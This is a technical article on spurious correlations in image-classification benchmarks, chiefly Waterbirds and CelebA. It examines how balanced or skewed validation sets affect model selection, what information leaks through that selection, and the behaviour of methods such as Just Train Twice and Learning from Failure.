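# Resampling validation data when a benchmark contains a spurious correlation

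## Spurious correlations, data splits and how models are chosen

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between the label a model should predict and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. The link may not hold where the model is later used. In one common collection of sentence pairs, for example, words such as "never" and "nobody" appear disproportionately in the pairs marked as contradictions because of how crowdworkers happened to write the sentences. A model can score well on those pairs by looking for negations while hardly comparing the sentences. A rule that relies on a spuriously correlated feature is called a shortcut.

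Researchers study shortcuts with benchmarks, which are public datasets for comparing training methods. They typically train models on data that contain the spurious correlation, then test them on data where it fails. Before the test, they choose among the trained models by comparing scores on a separate validation set, a step that gets less attention. The validation set may or may not contain the correlation. Some researchers object that if it does not, the scores reveal which feature the benchmark's designers intended models to use. These researchers therefore restore the correlation before choosing a model, either by resampling (drawing examples so that each kind makes up a chosen proportion) or by reweighting (keeping every example but counting some kinds more than others in the average).

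### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of this argument depends on one dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it from two photo collections for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which gives each bird's species and a pixel-by-pixel outline. The researchers used the outlines to cut each bird out of its photograph, then pasted it onto a scene from the second collection, Places. The water scenes show an ocean or a natural lake, and the land scenes show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. They labelled albatrosses, gulls, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird", and every other species "landbird".

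The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the background should not matter. But in the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. A classifier that uses only the background is therefore right 95% of the time on that data.

In this literature, a group is the set of all examples with the same combination of label and irrelevant feature. Waterbirds has four groups: landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land, and waterbirds on water. A group label identifies which group an image belongs to. The shortcut gives the right label for landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so these are aligned examples. The other two groups are conflicting examples, because the shortcut mislabels them.

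### Training, validation and test sets

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data three ways. The training set is what the model learns from. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and the loss $\ell$ a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Nothing in this formula mentions groups. Each image counts once, and in Waterbirds 4,555 of the 4,795 training images are aligned.

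The other 240 images don't reliably rule the shortcut out, even though a rule based only on the background gets all of them wrong. A large neural network can fit every training image in many different ways. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that large networks tend towards whichever solution requires the least memorising. Their evidence comes from simulations, a simplified linear model and two image datasets. When the irrelevant feature is common and easy to detect, that solution can be to use the feature for the majority and memorise the exceptions. Training accuracy then looks perfect on all four groups, and the shortcut shows up only on new images.

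Researchers therefore need data the model has not learned from. They use the validation set for model selection, which covers the choices that training itself does not make. These include choosing hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters) or the strength of the penalty on large parameter values. They also include choosing among checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. Early stopping means ending training before the model has completely fitted the training data, often by keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score. Researchers may also use validation scores to choose between training methods. They use the test set last, only to compute the score reported in the paper.

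CUB has an official split into training and test photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and their co-authors kept it and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation. They then chose backgrounds separately for each set. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) report the resulting counts in *SAGE*, a paper on generating synthetic images to counter shortcuts.

| Group | Shortcut | Training | Validation | Test |
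|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | aligned | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | conflicting | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | conflicting | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | aligned | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

In the training set, a waterbird is about nineteen times as likely to be on water as on land. In the validation and test sets, waterbirds and landbirds are each equally likely to be on either background. The validation set is therefore balanced, meaning that the irrelevant feature takes each value equally often within each class. The classes still differ in size, with 933 landbirds and 266 waterbirds in the validation set. Luo and colleagues loosely describe the validation and test sets as approximately group-balanced, but the largest validation group is three and a half times the size of the smallest.

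A skewed validation set, by contrast, keeps the spurious correlation about as strong as it is in the training set. A shifted validation set is one whose distribution differs from the training set's, and a balanced set is one kind of shifted set.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of all examples that the model gets right. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group, $\min_g a_g$, where $a_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$. A model that classifies images by background alone has an average accuracy of 95% on the Waterbirds training set and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

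The average depends on how many examples each group contributes. Worst-group accuracy does not, except that a small group gives a noisy estimate. This creates an awkwardness in reporting results on Waterbirds, because a plain average over the test set describes a world in which half of all waterbirds are on land. Sagawa and colleagues wanted the average accuracy on data like the training data. So they measured accuracy separately on each group of test images and combined the four numbers using the training proportions:

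$$\sum_g p_g\, a_g,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of the training set that belongs to group $g$. The shares are 73.0%, 3.8%, 1.2% and 22.0%, in the order of the table.

The choice of average can change the reported accuracy substantially. Suppose a model correctly classifies 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Its plain average over the test set is 86.8%, but its average weighted by training proportions is 96.9%. Its worst-group accuracy is 60% regardless of the weighting.

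*Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) follows the same convention for average test accuracy. The calculation already reweights balanced data to imitate skewed data, but the paper uses it only to report results, not to choose models.

The invented model is similar to a real one. Sagawa and colleagues used standard training on a ResNet-50, an image-recognition network pretrained on other images. After 300 passes through the Waterbirds training set, it had perfect accuracy on every training group. On the test set, its weighted average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

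The 60.0% worst-group accuracy from standard training depends on the training settings. It fell to 21.3% when the penalty on large parameter values was made ten thousand times stronger and the learning rate was lowered to keep training stable. With the ordinary settings and only one pass through the training data, it fell to 6.7%. The weighted average accuracy barely changed, at 95.7% and 93.8%. Later papers report higher worst-group accuracy for standard training on the same benchmark, with 73.2% in Luo and colleagues and 74.9% in Rudner and colleagues. Sampling noise on the test images accounts for only about two points, so most of the spread must come from the training recipe and how each team chose its model.

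### CelebA

The second standard benchmark is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to predict whether a person has blond hair, and the irrelevant feature is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Blond men are the rare group. Luo and colleagues count 1,387 of them among the 162,770 training images, or 0.85%.

The correlation is less clear-cut than the one in Waterbirds. Dark-haired women are the largest group, so a model that labeled every woman blond would be wrong about three-quarters of them. A model can still gain accuracy by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair, because 98% of the men in the training set are not blond. The blond men are therefore the conflicting examples that matter in practice.

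Choosing a model by its average accuracy on data similar to the test set can favour one that misclassifies most of its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. The approach came from earlier work, but they devised a new training algorithm for it. On CelebA with ordinary settings, the model's average test accuracy was 94.7% and its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. With early stopping, the average dropped to 91.8% and worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3%.

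Sagawa and colleagues kept CelebA's original division into training, validation and test images. Blond men make up 182 of the 19,867 validation images, or 0.92%, which is close to their share in training. The rarest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, makes up 1.2% of the training images but 11.1% of the validation images. The two datasets that papers in this field most often report together therefore test methods under different conditions, because the validation data used to select models keeps the spurious correlation in CelebA but not in Waterbirds.

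### Why the Waterbirds validation set is balanced

Sagawa and colleagues explain in an appendix that they resampled the validation set to measure accuracy more reliably, since Waterbirds is small. If they had kept the training proportions, only about 5% of the 266 waterbirds in the validation set, or 13 images, would have been on land. Each image would then have changed a model's accuracy on that group by almost eight percentage points. With 133 images, each one changes it by three quarters of a point. They also wanted to compare standard training, reweighting and group DRO using a stable set of hyperparameters, and noisy validation scores would have made the choice of those hyperparameters partly random.

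They noted that they could do this only because they controlled how the images were made. More images of waterbirds on land are easy to make by pasting gulls onto forest backgrounds, but nobody can produce more blond male celebrities for CelebA that way. CelebA hardly needs them, because it is so large that its skewed validation set still has 182 blond men, compared with 133 waterbirds on land in the balanced Waterbirds set. Skew makes worst-group accuracy hard to estimate only when the dataset is small.

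In the same appendix, Sagawa and colleagues warned that in a typical application the validation set might be a random portion of the available training data, and that "this is not the case here". They expected tuning hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy to be "more challenging and noisy" if the validation set were skewed too. The Waterbirds download page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts public datasets and models, repeats the passage nearly word for word and adds that the dataset's construction creates a shift between the training data and the validation and test data.

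This fairly modest caveat concerns the difficulty of tuning by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels in the validation set. It does not address researchers who lack group labels and tune by average accuracy. For them, balancing the validation set changes what the average measures, as well as reducing noise. A model that uses only the background scores 50% on the balanced set but would score 95% on a skewed one.

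### Who has the group labels

Papers in this field usually sort methods by how much group information they use. The most demanding methods need group labels in training. The standard example is Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group and so needs the group label of every training image, though the trained model takes only the image as input. These methods normally use group labels in validation as well, to choose the hyperparameters and the checkpoint.

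Annotating a whole training set with group labels is expensive. In its short history of the field, *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) describes a series of later methods that stopped using group labels in training but still relied on them in validation. For CelebA, this means annotating 19,867 images instead of 162,770.

"Validation only" covers two different uses. Some methods use the labels only to compute worst-group accuracy when choosing among trained models. Others fit part of the model to the labelled validation images, which makes those images training data. Rudner and colleagues, for instance, use 85% of the validation set to shape the model and the other 15% to tune hyperparameters.

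Some methods use no group labels at all. *ExMap*, for example, estimates the groups by clustering heatmaps that show which pixels a model relied on, and uses these estimates in place of annotations. Without real or estimated groups, researchers can't compute worst-group accuracy and must select models by another measure, the simplest being average accuracy on whatever validation set is available.

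Results tables use ticks and crosses to show whether a method had group labels, commonly with one column for training and one for validation. Having validation labels is easily confused with having a balanced validation set, which the columns don't show. Luo and colleagues confuse them when they describe the methods with validation labels as relying on "manually curated, group-balanced validation sets", which fits Waterbirds but not the official CelebA split. The confusion matters more for the methods with no labels. Privileged information is knowledge that a method is supposed to lack, and it includes the distribution of the test set as well as group labels. A method with crosses in both columns can still have picked its checkpoint on the 1,199 balanced validation images of Waterbirds, where the backgrounds follow the same even split as in the test set.

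## How a balanced validation set reveals the intended feature

A research team can choose a checkpoint on the balanced Waterbirds validation set without ever opening the file that lists the backgrounds. Critics of this practice reply that the bird labels are enough to give the backgrounds away. Their argument has five steps:

1. The training data favour the shortcut.
2. A balanced validation set contains many conflicting examples with their true labels.
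3. Average accuracy on that set therefore penalises a model that uses the shortcut.
4. Choosing the model with the highest average passes this evidence on to the chosen model.
5. A method whose designers say it works without such evidence has then received it.

The evidence in question is error information, meaning true labels on conflicting examples that show the shortcut's predictions there to be wrong.

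### Why training favours the shortcut

Taken literally, the first premise is false for Waterbirds. A rule that identified every bird correctly would be right on all the training images, while the background rule is right on only 95%. Networks tend to rely on the background because they learn some features more easily than others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls this tendency shortcut bias or simplicity bias. It cites a toy experiment in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied on colour over scale, scale over shape, and shape over orientation, regardless of architecture or training algorithm.

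The strength of the correlation determines how much accuracy a network loses by relying on the easy feature. *Attention IoU* (2025), a paper on detecting bias through heatmaps, varied the share of training birds on matching backgrounds from 50% to 100%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%. The validation set was balanced at every setting, so however the researchers used it, it did not prevent the fall.

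We assume that the shortcut is about as accurate as the intended rule on the training data and is easier for the network to learn.

### How the average changes the winner

In Waterbirds, the background conflicts with the bird type in 599 of the 1,199 validation images, compared with 5% of the training images.

Two invented models show how those images affect the average. Model X leans on the background and scores 99% on aligned examples and 40% on conflicting ones. Model Y relies more on the bird and scores 93% and 85%. If a share $r$ of the validation set is aligned, a model with accuracy $a$ on aligned examples and $c$ on conflicting examples has an average accuracy of

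$$A(r) = r\,a + (1-r)\,c.$$

| Share of aligned examples | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| 95% | 96.1% | 92.6% |
| 88.2% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 50% | 69.5% | 89.0% |

X scores higher than Y on the skewed set but lower on the balanced one. The order flips at $r \approx 0.88$, where $r$ is the fraction of aligned examples, because X's six-point lead on aligned examples then offsets Y's 45-point lead on conflicting ones, $6r = 45(1-r)$. Computing these averages takes only the models' predictions and the true bird labels, so it doesn't require knowing which images are conflicting, or even that backgrounds matter.

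Real models can differ in much the same way. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds with group DRO and a strong penalty on large parameter values, its weighted average accuracy was 96.6% and its worst-group accuracy was 84.6%. Their standard network scored 97.3% and 60.0%. Selecting by the weighted average would favor the standard network, which was 0.7 points better overall but almost 25 points worse on the worst group.

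*Agree to Disagree* (2022) is an example of selection by plain average accuracy. Its method trains networks that agree on the training data but disagree on unlabelled images from the distribution where they will be used. For Waterbirds, those images came from the balanced validation set. Training used no labels from that set, but hyperparameter selection used them to compute the two networks' average validation accuracy.

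Average accuracy on the balanced set is still an imperfect guide to worst-group accuracy, because the classes differ in size. Improving accuracy on landbirds on water by ten percentage points raises the average by 3.9 points, while the same improvement on waterbirds on land raises it by only 1.1. A model that always answered "landbird" would score 77.8%, far above the 50% of a pure background rule. Relying on the background therefore lowers the average, but mostly through errors on landbirds, so a model can have the highest average while doing badly on waterbirds on land.

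### How much information a choice can carry

Selection passes information to the final model through the choice of which candidate to keep, even though it doesn't change any candidate's parameters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* compares model development to a closed physical system containing a dataset, annotations, the built-in biases of the learning method and the developers' knowledge. No new information about the data the model will later be used on can arise inside this system. If developers choose hyperparameters using labelled samples from those later data, they let in information from outside. The textbook gives this as its first example of information leakage.

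Information theory puts a ceiling on how much gets in. Suppose a team trains $K$ candidates without looking at the validation set $V$, and then selects candidate number $J$ by its validation score. The mutual information $I(V;J)$ measures how much the choice tells us about the validation set. It cannot exceed the entropy $H(J)$, the uncertainty about which candidate will win, and that is largest when all $K$ are equally likely:

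$$I(V;J) \le H(J) \le \log_2 K.$$

A choice between two candidates conveys at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among 350 checkpoints conveys at most 8.5 bits. With ten hyperparameter settings and 350 checkpoints for each, the limit is 11.8 bits, which is less information than twelve bird labels could carry.

The number of bits needed to choose a model is a poor guide to how much the choice affects accuracy. Choosing Y over X takes one bit and raises accuracy on conflicting examples from 40% to 85%. One bit is enough because training has already produced a model that recognises birds fairly well, and the validation set is only needed to identify it. If all the candidates rely on the background, selecting among them with a balanced validation set can't produce a good bird classifier.

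The limit also holds only for a fixed list of candidates. A researcher who picks a winner, redesigns the method around it and tries again can gain up to $\log_2 K$ more bits each time. Studying the scores can reveal more than knowing the winner. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* suggests that public benchmarks could publish the ranking of submissions but hide the scores. That would reduce the leak, though a ranking still shows which method did best.

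### What designers say their methods lack

Whether the fifth premise applies depends on what the designers claimed. *Just Train Twice* (2021) claims in its subtitle to improve robustness "without Training Group Information". The paper uses the original Waterbirds splits, including the balanced validation set. This is consistent with the subtitle, which doesn't mention validation.

In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) extract a smaller network from a fully trained one. They say their method needs no prior knowledge of the spurious correlation and no group annotations in either the training or the validation set. But somebody has to choose the method's settings, such as the strength of the penalty that keeps the extracted network small. If that person uses balanced data to choose them, the method can still work without group annotations, but the claim that it needs no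 prior knowledge has to be qualified.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* that several methods described as unsupervised need group-balanced or group-annotated validation sets. They call the role of the validation set "crucial yet often ignored".

Researchers can also give different methods different validation sets. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. It validates its own method on data with the training correlations and uses a balanced set only for certain competing methods, which it marks with a dagger. Any advantage from the balanced set therefore goes to those methods.

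### One set of images, two tasks

The argument is strongest when the correlation is perfect. Suppose every landbird in a training set is on land and every waterbird is on water. One researcher wants to classify the birds and another the backgrounds. Both write 0 for land and 1 for water, so their training files are identical. If the correlation is also perfect in the validation set, their validation files are identical too.

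If both researchers use the same training algorithm, hyperparameter search and stopping rule, they will end up with the same model, apart from random variation between runs. No procedure that uses only these files can identify the intended task.

The difference shows up on a landbird on water. The first researcher wants 0 and the second wants 1, so whatever the model answers is right for exactly one of them. On any conflicting group, the two accuracies of a single model must satisfy

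$$a_{\text{bird}} + a_{\text{background}} = 100\%.$$

If a procedure does better than chance for one researcher, it does worse than chance by the same amount for the other. Pretraining doesn't change this. A network pretrained to name objects might classify images by bird rather than background, which would help the first researcher and hurt the second by the same amount.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* illustrates this with coloured shapes. If colour and shape always match in training, an opponent who chooses the task afterwards can pick whichever feature is harder for the model. The textbook says that conference papers often claim to solve this problem without knowing the task, but usually rely on a "hidden ingredient".

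A balanced validation set can supply the missing information, which is whether the intended feature is the bird or the background. Once the validation images include landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, the two researchers' files differ on every such image. One of these images with its label would be enough to tell the files apart, but more images help because real models also make mistakes for other reasons. A choice between two models can then convey whether the intended feature is the bird or the background.

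Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran a version of this thought experiment in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, using Waterbirds-100, a dataset in which bird type and background match in every training image. Their method uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, to find the part of an image that fits a phrase such as "a photo of a bird". It then penalises the classifier for relying on pixels elsewhere. To change the task, they kept the training set, switched to phrases about landscapes and outdoor scenes, and relabelled the validation and test images by background.

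With the background as the target, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 86.75% across the four groups and scored 72.90% on the worst one. The phrases raised these figures by 2.22 and 7.32 points. They explicitly identify the feature to use, but the relabelled validation set was balanced, so any choice made using it could also have revealed that feature.

Petryk and colleagues found it surprising that, when the target was the bird, a method that learns which parts of an image to use without any description of the task beat a simple class-weighting method by about seven points on the worst group. The method may have a built-in bias toward compact objects like birds, or selection on balanced validation data may have helped it. Testing it on the background task with a skewed validation set would help separate these explanations, because a bias toward birds should lower its score there.

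### Waterbirds-100 with a skewed validation set

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used the same Waterbirds-100 splits but changed the validation set. They were testing model guidance, which trains a network to classify images correctly and to base its answers on a chosen part of each image. The second part needs an attribution map, a heatmap of how much each location contributed to the answer. They minimised

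$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ penalises attribution in the wrong place, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. One choice for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$, which they call the Energy loss, is minus the share of positive attribution that falls inside a box drawn around the bird. For the background task, they rewarded attribution outside the box instead. They used boxes for a random 1% of the training images.

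The validation set that came with the splits was balanced, like the test set. Rao and colleagues objected that using it to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints would leak information about the test distribution, so they kept only the two aligned groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The validation labels were then the same for both tasks, so checkpoint selection could no longer favour the intended feature by penalising errors caused by the shortcut.

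The table gives their test accuracies on the conflicting groups. The two targets are "bird" and "background", and all the guided models use the Energy loss. Guidance can apply to a detailed attribution map at the network's input or a coarser one at its final layer. B-cos networks are designed so that their attribution maps follow directly from their computations.

| Model | Landbirds on water: bird | Landbirds on water: background | Waterbirds on land: bird | Waterbirds on land: background |
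|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard, unguided | 39.6% | 60.4% | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| Standard, guided at input | 42.4% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 52.4% |
| Standard, guided at final layer | 56.1% | 59.4% | 60.7% | 56.5% |
| B-cos, unguided | 37.2% | 62.8% | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| B-cos, guided at input | 40.4% | 70.2% | 56.1% | 62.8% |

For the unguided models, the two accuracies on each group add up to 100% because the same predictions are compared with opposite labels. The totals therefore illustrate the thought experiment but don't test it. The individual accuracies show that the standard network learned a mixture of the two features, even though they were perfectly correlated in training. Its predictions matched the background on 60.4% of landbirds on water, but matched the bird on 53.7% of waterbirds on land.

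With guidance, the sums can exceed 100%, because the two tasks now lead to different models. For the standard network guided at the final layer, they are 115.5% for landbirds on water and 117.2% for waterbirds on land. Because the validation set is skewed, this difference can be attributed to the boxes, which distinguish the two tasks. Guidance at the input had much less effect on the standard network, with sums of 93.1% and 100.3%.

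These gains are modest and noisy. With guidance at the final layer, accuracy on landbirds on water had a standard deviation of seven points across runs. Rao and colleagues say that guidance improved accuracy in almost all cases, but that was not true of the standard network on the background task. Its overall accuracy was 78.1% without guidance, and three of the four guided versions scored lower.

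The skewed validation set also has a drawback. Rao and colleagues trained for 350 passes through the data and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the aligned images, where almost every model does well. On the aligned test groups, the unguided standard network scored 99.4% for landbirds on land and 97.7% for waterbirds on water. Guidance at the final layer changed these to 99.5% and 97.0%.

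Suppose the validation set contained only the 467 and 133 aligned images of the original Waterbirds. At those rates, the unguided network would get about 594.1 of the 600 right and the guided one 593.7. The unguided network would lead by less than half an image, even though it is 16.5 points worse on landbirds on water. When checkpoints are this close, one or two images or the tie-breaking rule can decide which one is selected.

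The choice of validation set may also help explain why the two teams' baselines differ so much. When the target was the background, Petryk and colleagues' standard network scored 72.90% on its worst group, and Rao and colleagues' scored 46.3%. Petryk's team had balanced validation images with background labels, while Rao's team had only aligned images. Differences in their training recipes may account for some or all of the gap, and the two causes can't be separated using the published scores alone.

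### Where the leakage argument comes from

Rao and colleagues credit the paper that introduced Waterbirds with the point that the balanced validation set leaks information about the test distribution. In that paper's appendix, however, Sagawa and colleagues discuss only measurement noise and stable tuning. Rao and colleagues drew the conclusion about leakage themselves, though it follows reasonably from Sagawa and colleagues' description of the data.

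*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) raises a similar objection about VQA-CP, a visual question-answering benchmark whose training and test distributions are roughly the inverse of each other. The benchmark had no official validation set, and many researchers tuned their methods on the test set. The paper objects that this defeats the benchmark's purpose, which is to simulate an unknown test distribution. The problem is more serious than the one in Waterbirds because tuning on the test set can fit a method to the particular test questions, whereas the Waterbirds validation set contains different photographs from the test set and mainly reveals how birds and backgrounds are combined.

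*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) comes closer to the Waterbirds case. It discusses validation data split off from the test set and says that access to the test distribution "sometimes contradicts the setting of debiasing". Whether it does depends on what a method's designers claimed to do without. Disclosing the access would address part of the problem. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that researchers using DomainBed, a benchmark suite for models facing unfamiliar kinds of data, are asked to label results as oracle selection when they made the selection with access to test-distribution data.

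### When the training set already contains exceptions

The two-task argument is somewhat weaker on the usual version of Waterbirds. At a 95% correlation, relabelling the training images by background would change 240 labels. The two researchers' files are no longer identical, so a procedure could in principle distinguish the two tasks. Some error information is therefore legitimately available before anyone looks at a balanced validation set.

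Researchers can create a validation set by holding out part of the training data. *AIM* (2025), which tests a method on both versions of Waterbirds, sets aside 20% of the training data to choose hyperparameters. A random fifth of the usual training set would contain about 48 images in which the background conflicts with the bird type, while a random fifth of the Waterbirds-100 training set would contain none.

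Other methods use the conflicting examples during training. According to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, *Just Train Twice* first trains a network briefly and records which training images it gets wrong. It then trains a new network from scratch and gives those images extra weight. A network tends to learn the shortcut first, so many of its early mistakes are conflicting examples.

The 240 training exceptions are still less useful for selection than the 599 in the balanced validation set. A large network can memorise all 240, so its accuracy on them doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on new images. A network that hasn't yet learned to recognise birds can also treat a few exceptions as mislabelled backgrounds. The network can't memorise held-out images, and having hundreds of them makes it less likely that anyone will mistake the exceptions for labelling errors.

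Suppose one model is more accurate on conflicting examples and another is more accurate on aligned ones. If a fraction $r$ of the validation set is aligned, the first model has higher average accuracy only when its advantage on conflicting examples is more than $r/(1-r)$ times its disadvantage on aligned ones. This ratio is 1 on a balanced set and 19 when 95% of examples are aligned.

With its 45-point advantage on conflicting examples, Model Y could therefore lose up to 2.4 points on aligned examples and still win on the skewed set, but it loses six. If Y had scored 97% on aligned examples instead of 93%, it would have beaten X on the skewed set by 96.4% to 96.1%, without any rebalancing. When the correlation is perfect, $r$ is 1 and no advantage on conflicting examples can make up for even a tiny loss on aligned ones.

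## Which training decisions carry the information

A validation set can affect the final model only if someone uses it to make a decision. Researchers use it to set hyperparameters and choose checkpoints, and some fit part of the model to it. They also copy published settings that earlier researchers chose using balanced data or group labels. Restoring the spurious correlation to the validation set affects some of these decisions much more than others.

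### Just Train Twice

Two hyperparameters determine whether the method in *Just Train Twice* (2021) differs from standard training at all. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way for $T$ epochs, or passes through the training set.
2. Collect the training examples that this first network gets wrong. They form the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set with $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ copies of every example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
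4. Train a second network on the new set in the standard way, and discard the first.

The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

This is standard training if $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ is 1, or if $T$ is so large that the first network fits every training example, leaving $E$ empty. If $T$ is too small, the network makes mistakes of every kind, so its mistakes no longer identify the conflicting examples. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high for $T$ between 40 and 60 and fell outside that range.

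The researchers chose $T=60$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}=100$ for Waterbirds. Their figures for the error set imply roughly these numbers:

| Group | Original training images | In the error set | In the second training set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,900 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 6,900 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,500 |

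In the original training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 2% of the birds on land. In the second training set, the figures are about 68% and 56%, so the background is only a weak predictor of whether a bird is a waterbird.

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which are aligned examples. The researchers suggest that the first network misses them because waterbirds are rare in training. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping every image in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%, so the result depends mostly on how many images come from each group. Choosing $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ indirectly sets the group proportions for the second network, without requiring group labels on the training images.

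### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure, a 2020 method by Nam and colleagues, trains its two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased towards easy examples. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label, its loss is

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $q$ is a hyperparameter between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^{\,q}$, so examples that the network finds hard have little influence on it. The second network uses the ordinary loss, but weights each example by

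$$\frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1+\ell_2},$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the ordinary losses of the first and second networks on that example. An example that only the first network gets wrong receives a weight close to one.

As $q$ approaches zero, $p^{\,q}$ approaches one, so the first network loses its special bias and the method moves closer to standard training. *Just Train Twice* tuned $q$ for a comparison and chose 0.5 on both Waterbirds and CelebA. It chose 0.00001 on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The method's worst-group accuracy on this dataset was 58.8%, little better than the 57.4% from standard training.

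### Tuning by average or worst-group accuracy

Neither method needs group labels for training, but $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and $q$ must still be chosen. In its main experiments, *Just Train Twice* chose them by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels. It then repeated the choice using average validation accuracy, and also tested CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss over the fraction of training examples with the highest current loss. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

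| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Standard training scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA when tuned by worst-group accuracy. All three special methods fell below these figures when tuned by average accuracy. Tuning by average accuracy tended to favour a weaker penalty on large parameter values and more epochs of training, which both help a network memorise the conflicting examples.

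The Waterbirds results seem odd, because average accuracy on a balanced validation set should penalise the shortcut. A weighted average may explain this. The paper reports an average test accuracy of 97.3% for standard training, which matches its group accuracies only if they are weighted by the training proportions. A plain average over the test images would be about 86%. If the researchers tuned with the same weighting, they were in effect using a skewed validation set. CelebA doesn't have this ambiguity, because its validation set is already skewed.

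The researchers also tested how much validation data the method needs. They kept worst-group accuracy as the criterion and shrank the validation sets.

| Share of validation set used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The paper's caption says the drop with one twentieth of the validation data is on CelebA, but the drop is on Waterbirds in the paper's numbers. A twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images, of which perhaps seven show waterbirds on land. A twentieth of the CelebA validation set is 993 images, of which about nine show blond men. That many labelled examples from the rarest group can be enough to choose among a short list of settings, but it is too few to rely on.

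The method reached 81.1% on CelebA even with a skewed validation set. Restoring the correlation therefore doesn't stop hyperparameters from carrying information if researchers still select them by worst-group accuracy. They also have to switch to a criterion that ignores groups, such as average accuracy. Selection then reflects errors on conflicting examples only in proportion to how often those examples occur in training. The 2021 results suggest that older methods may do badly when tuned this way.

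### The choice of checkpoint

Just Train Twice requires choosing when to stop the first network, which is set by $T$, and at which epoch to stop the second. *Just Train Twice* reports training for up to 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and stopping every method at the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

They did this for standard training too, which may explain part of the spread in published baselines. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds after 300 epochs. The 2021 paper used the same learning rate and penalty but stopped training early, and got 72.6%. The batch size (the number of images per parameter update) also differed, so early stopping may not explain the entire gain.

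Choosing a good stopping point without any validation data is hard because a rule that works on one dataset can fail on another. Just Train Twice relies on the first network's worst-group accuracy starting low and improving with training. But LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, point out that this accuracy can also start high and then decline. They found that a method that allows for this did much better on CivilComments.

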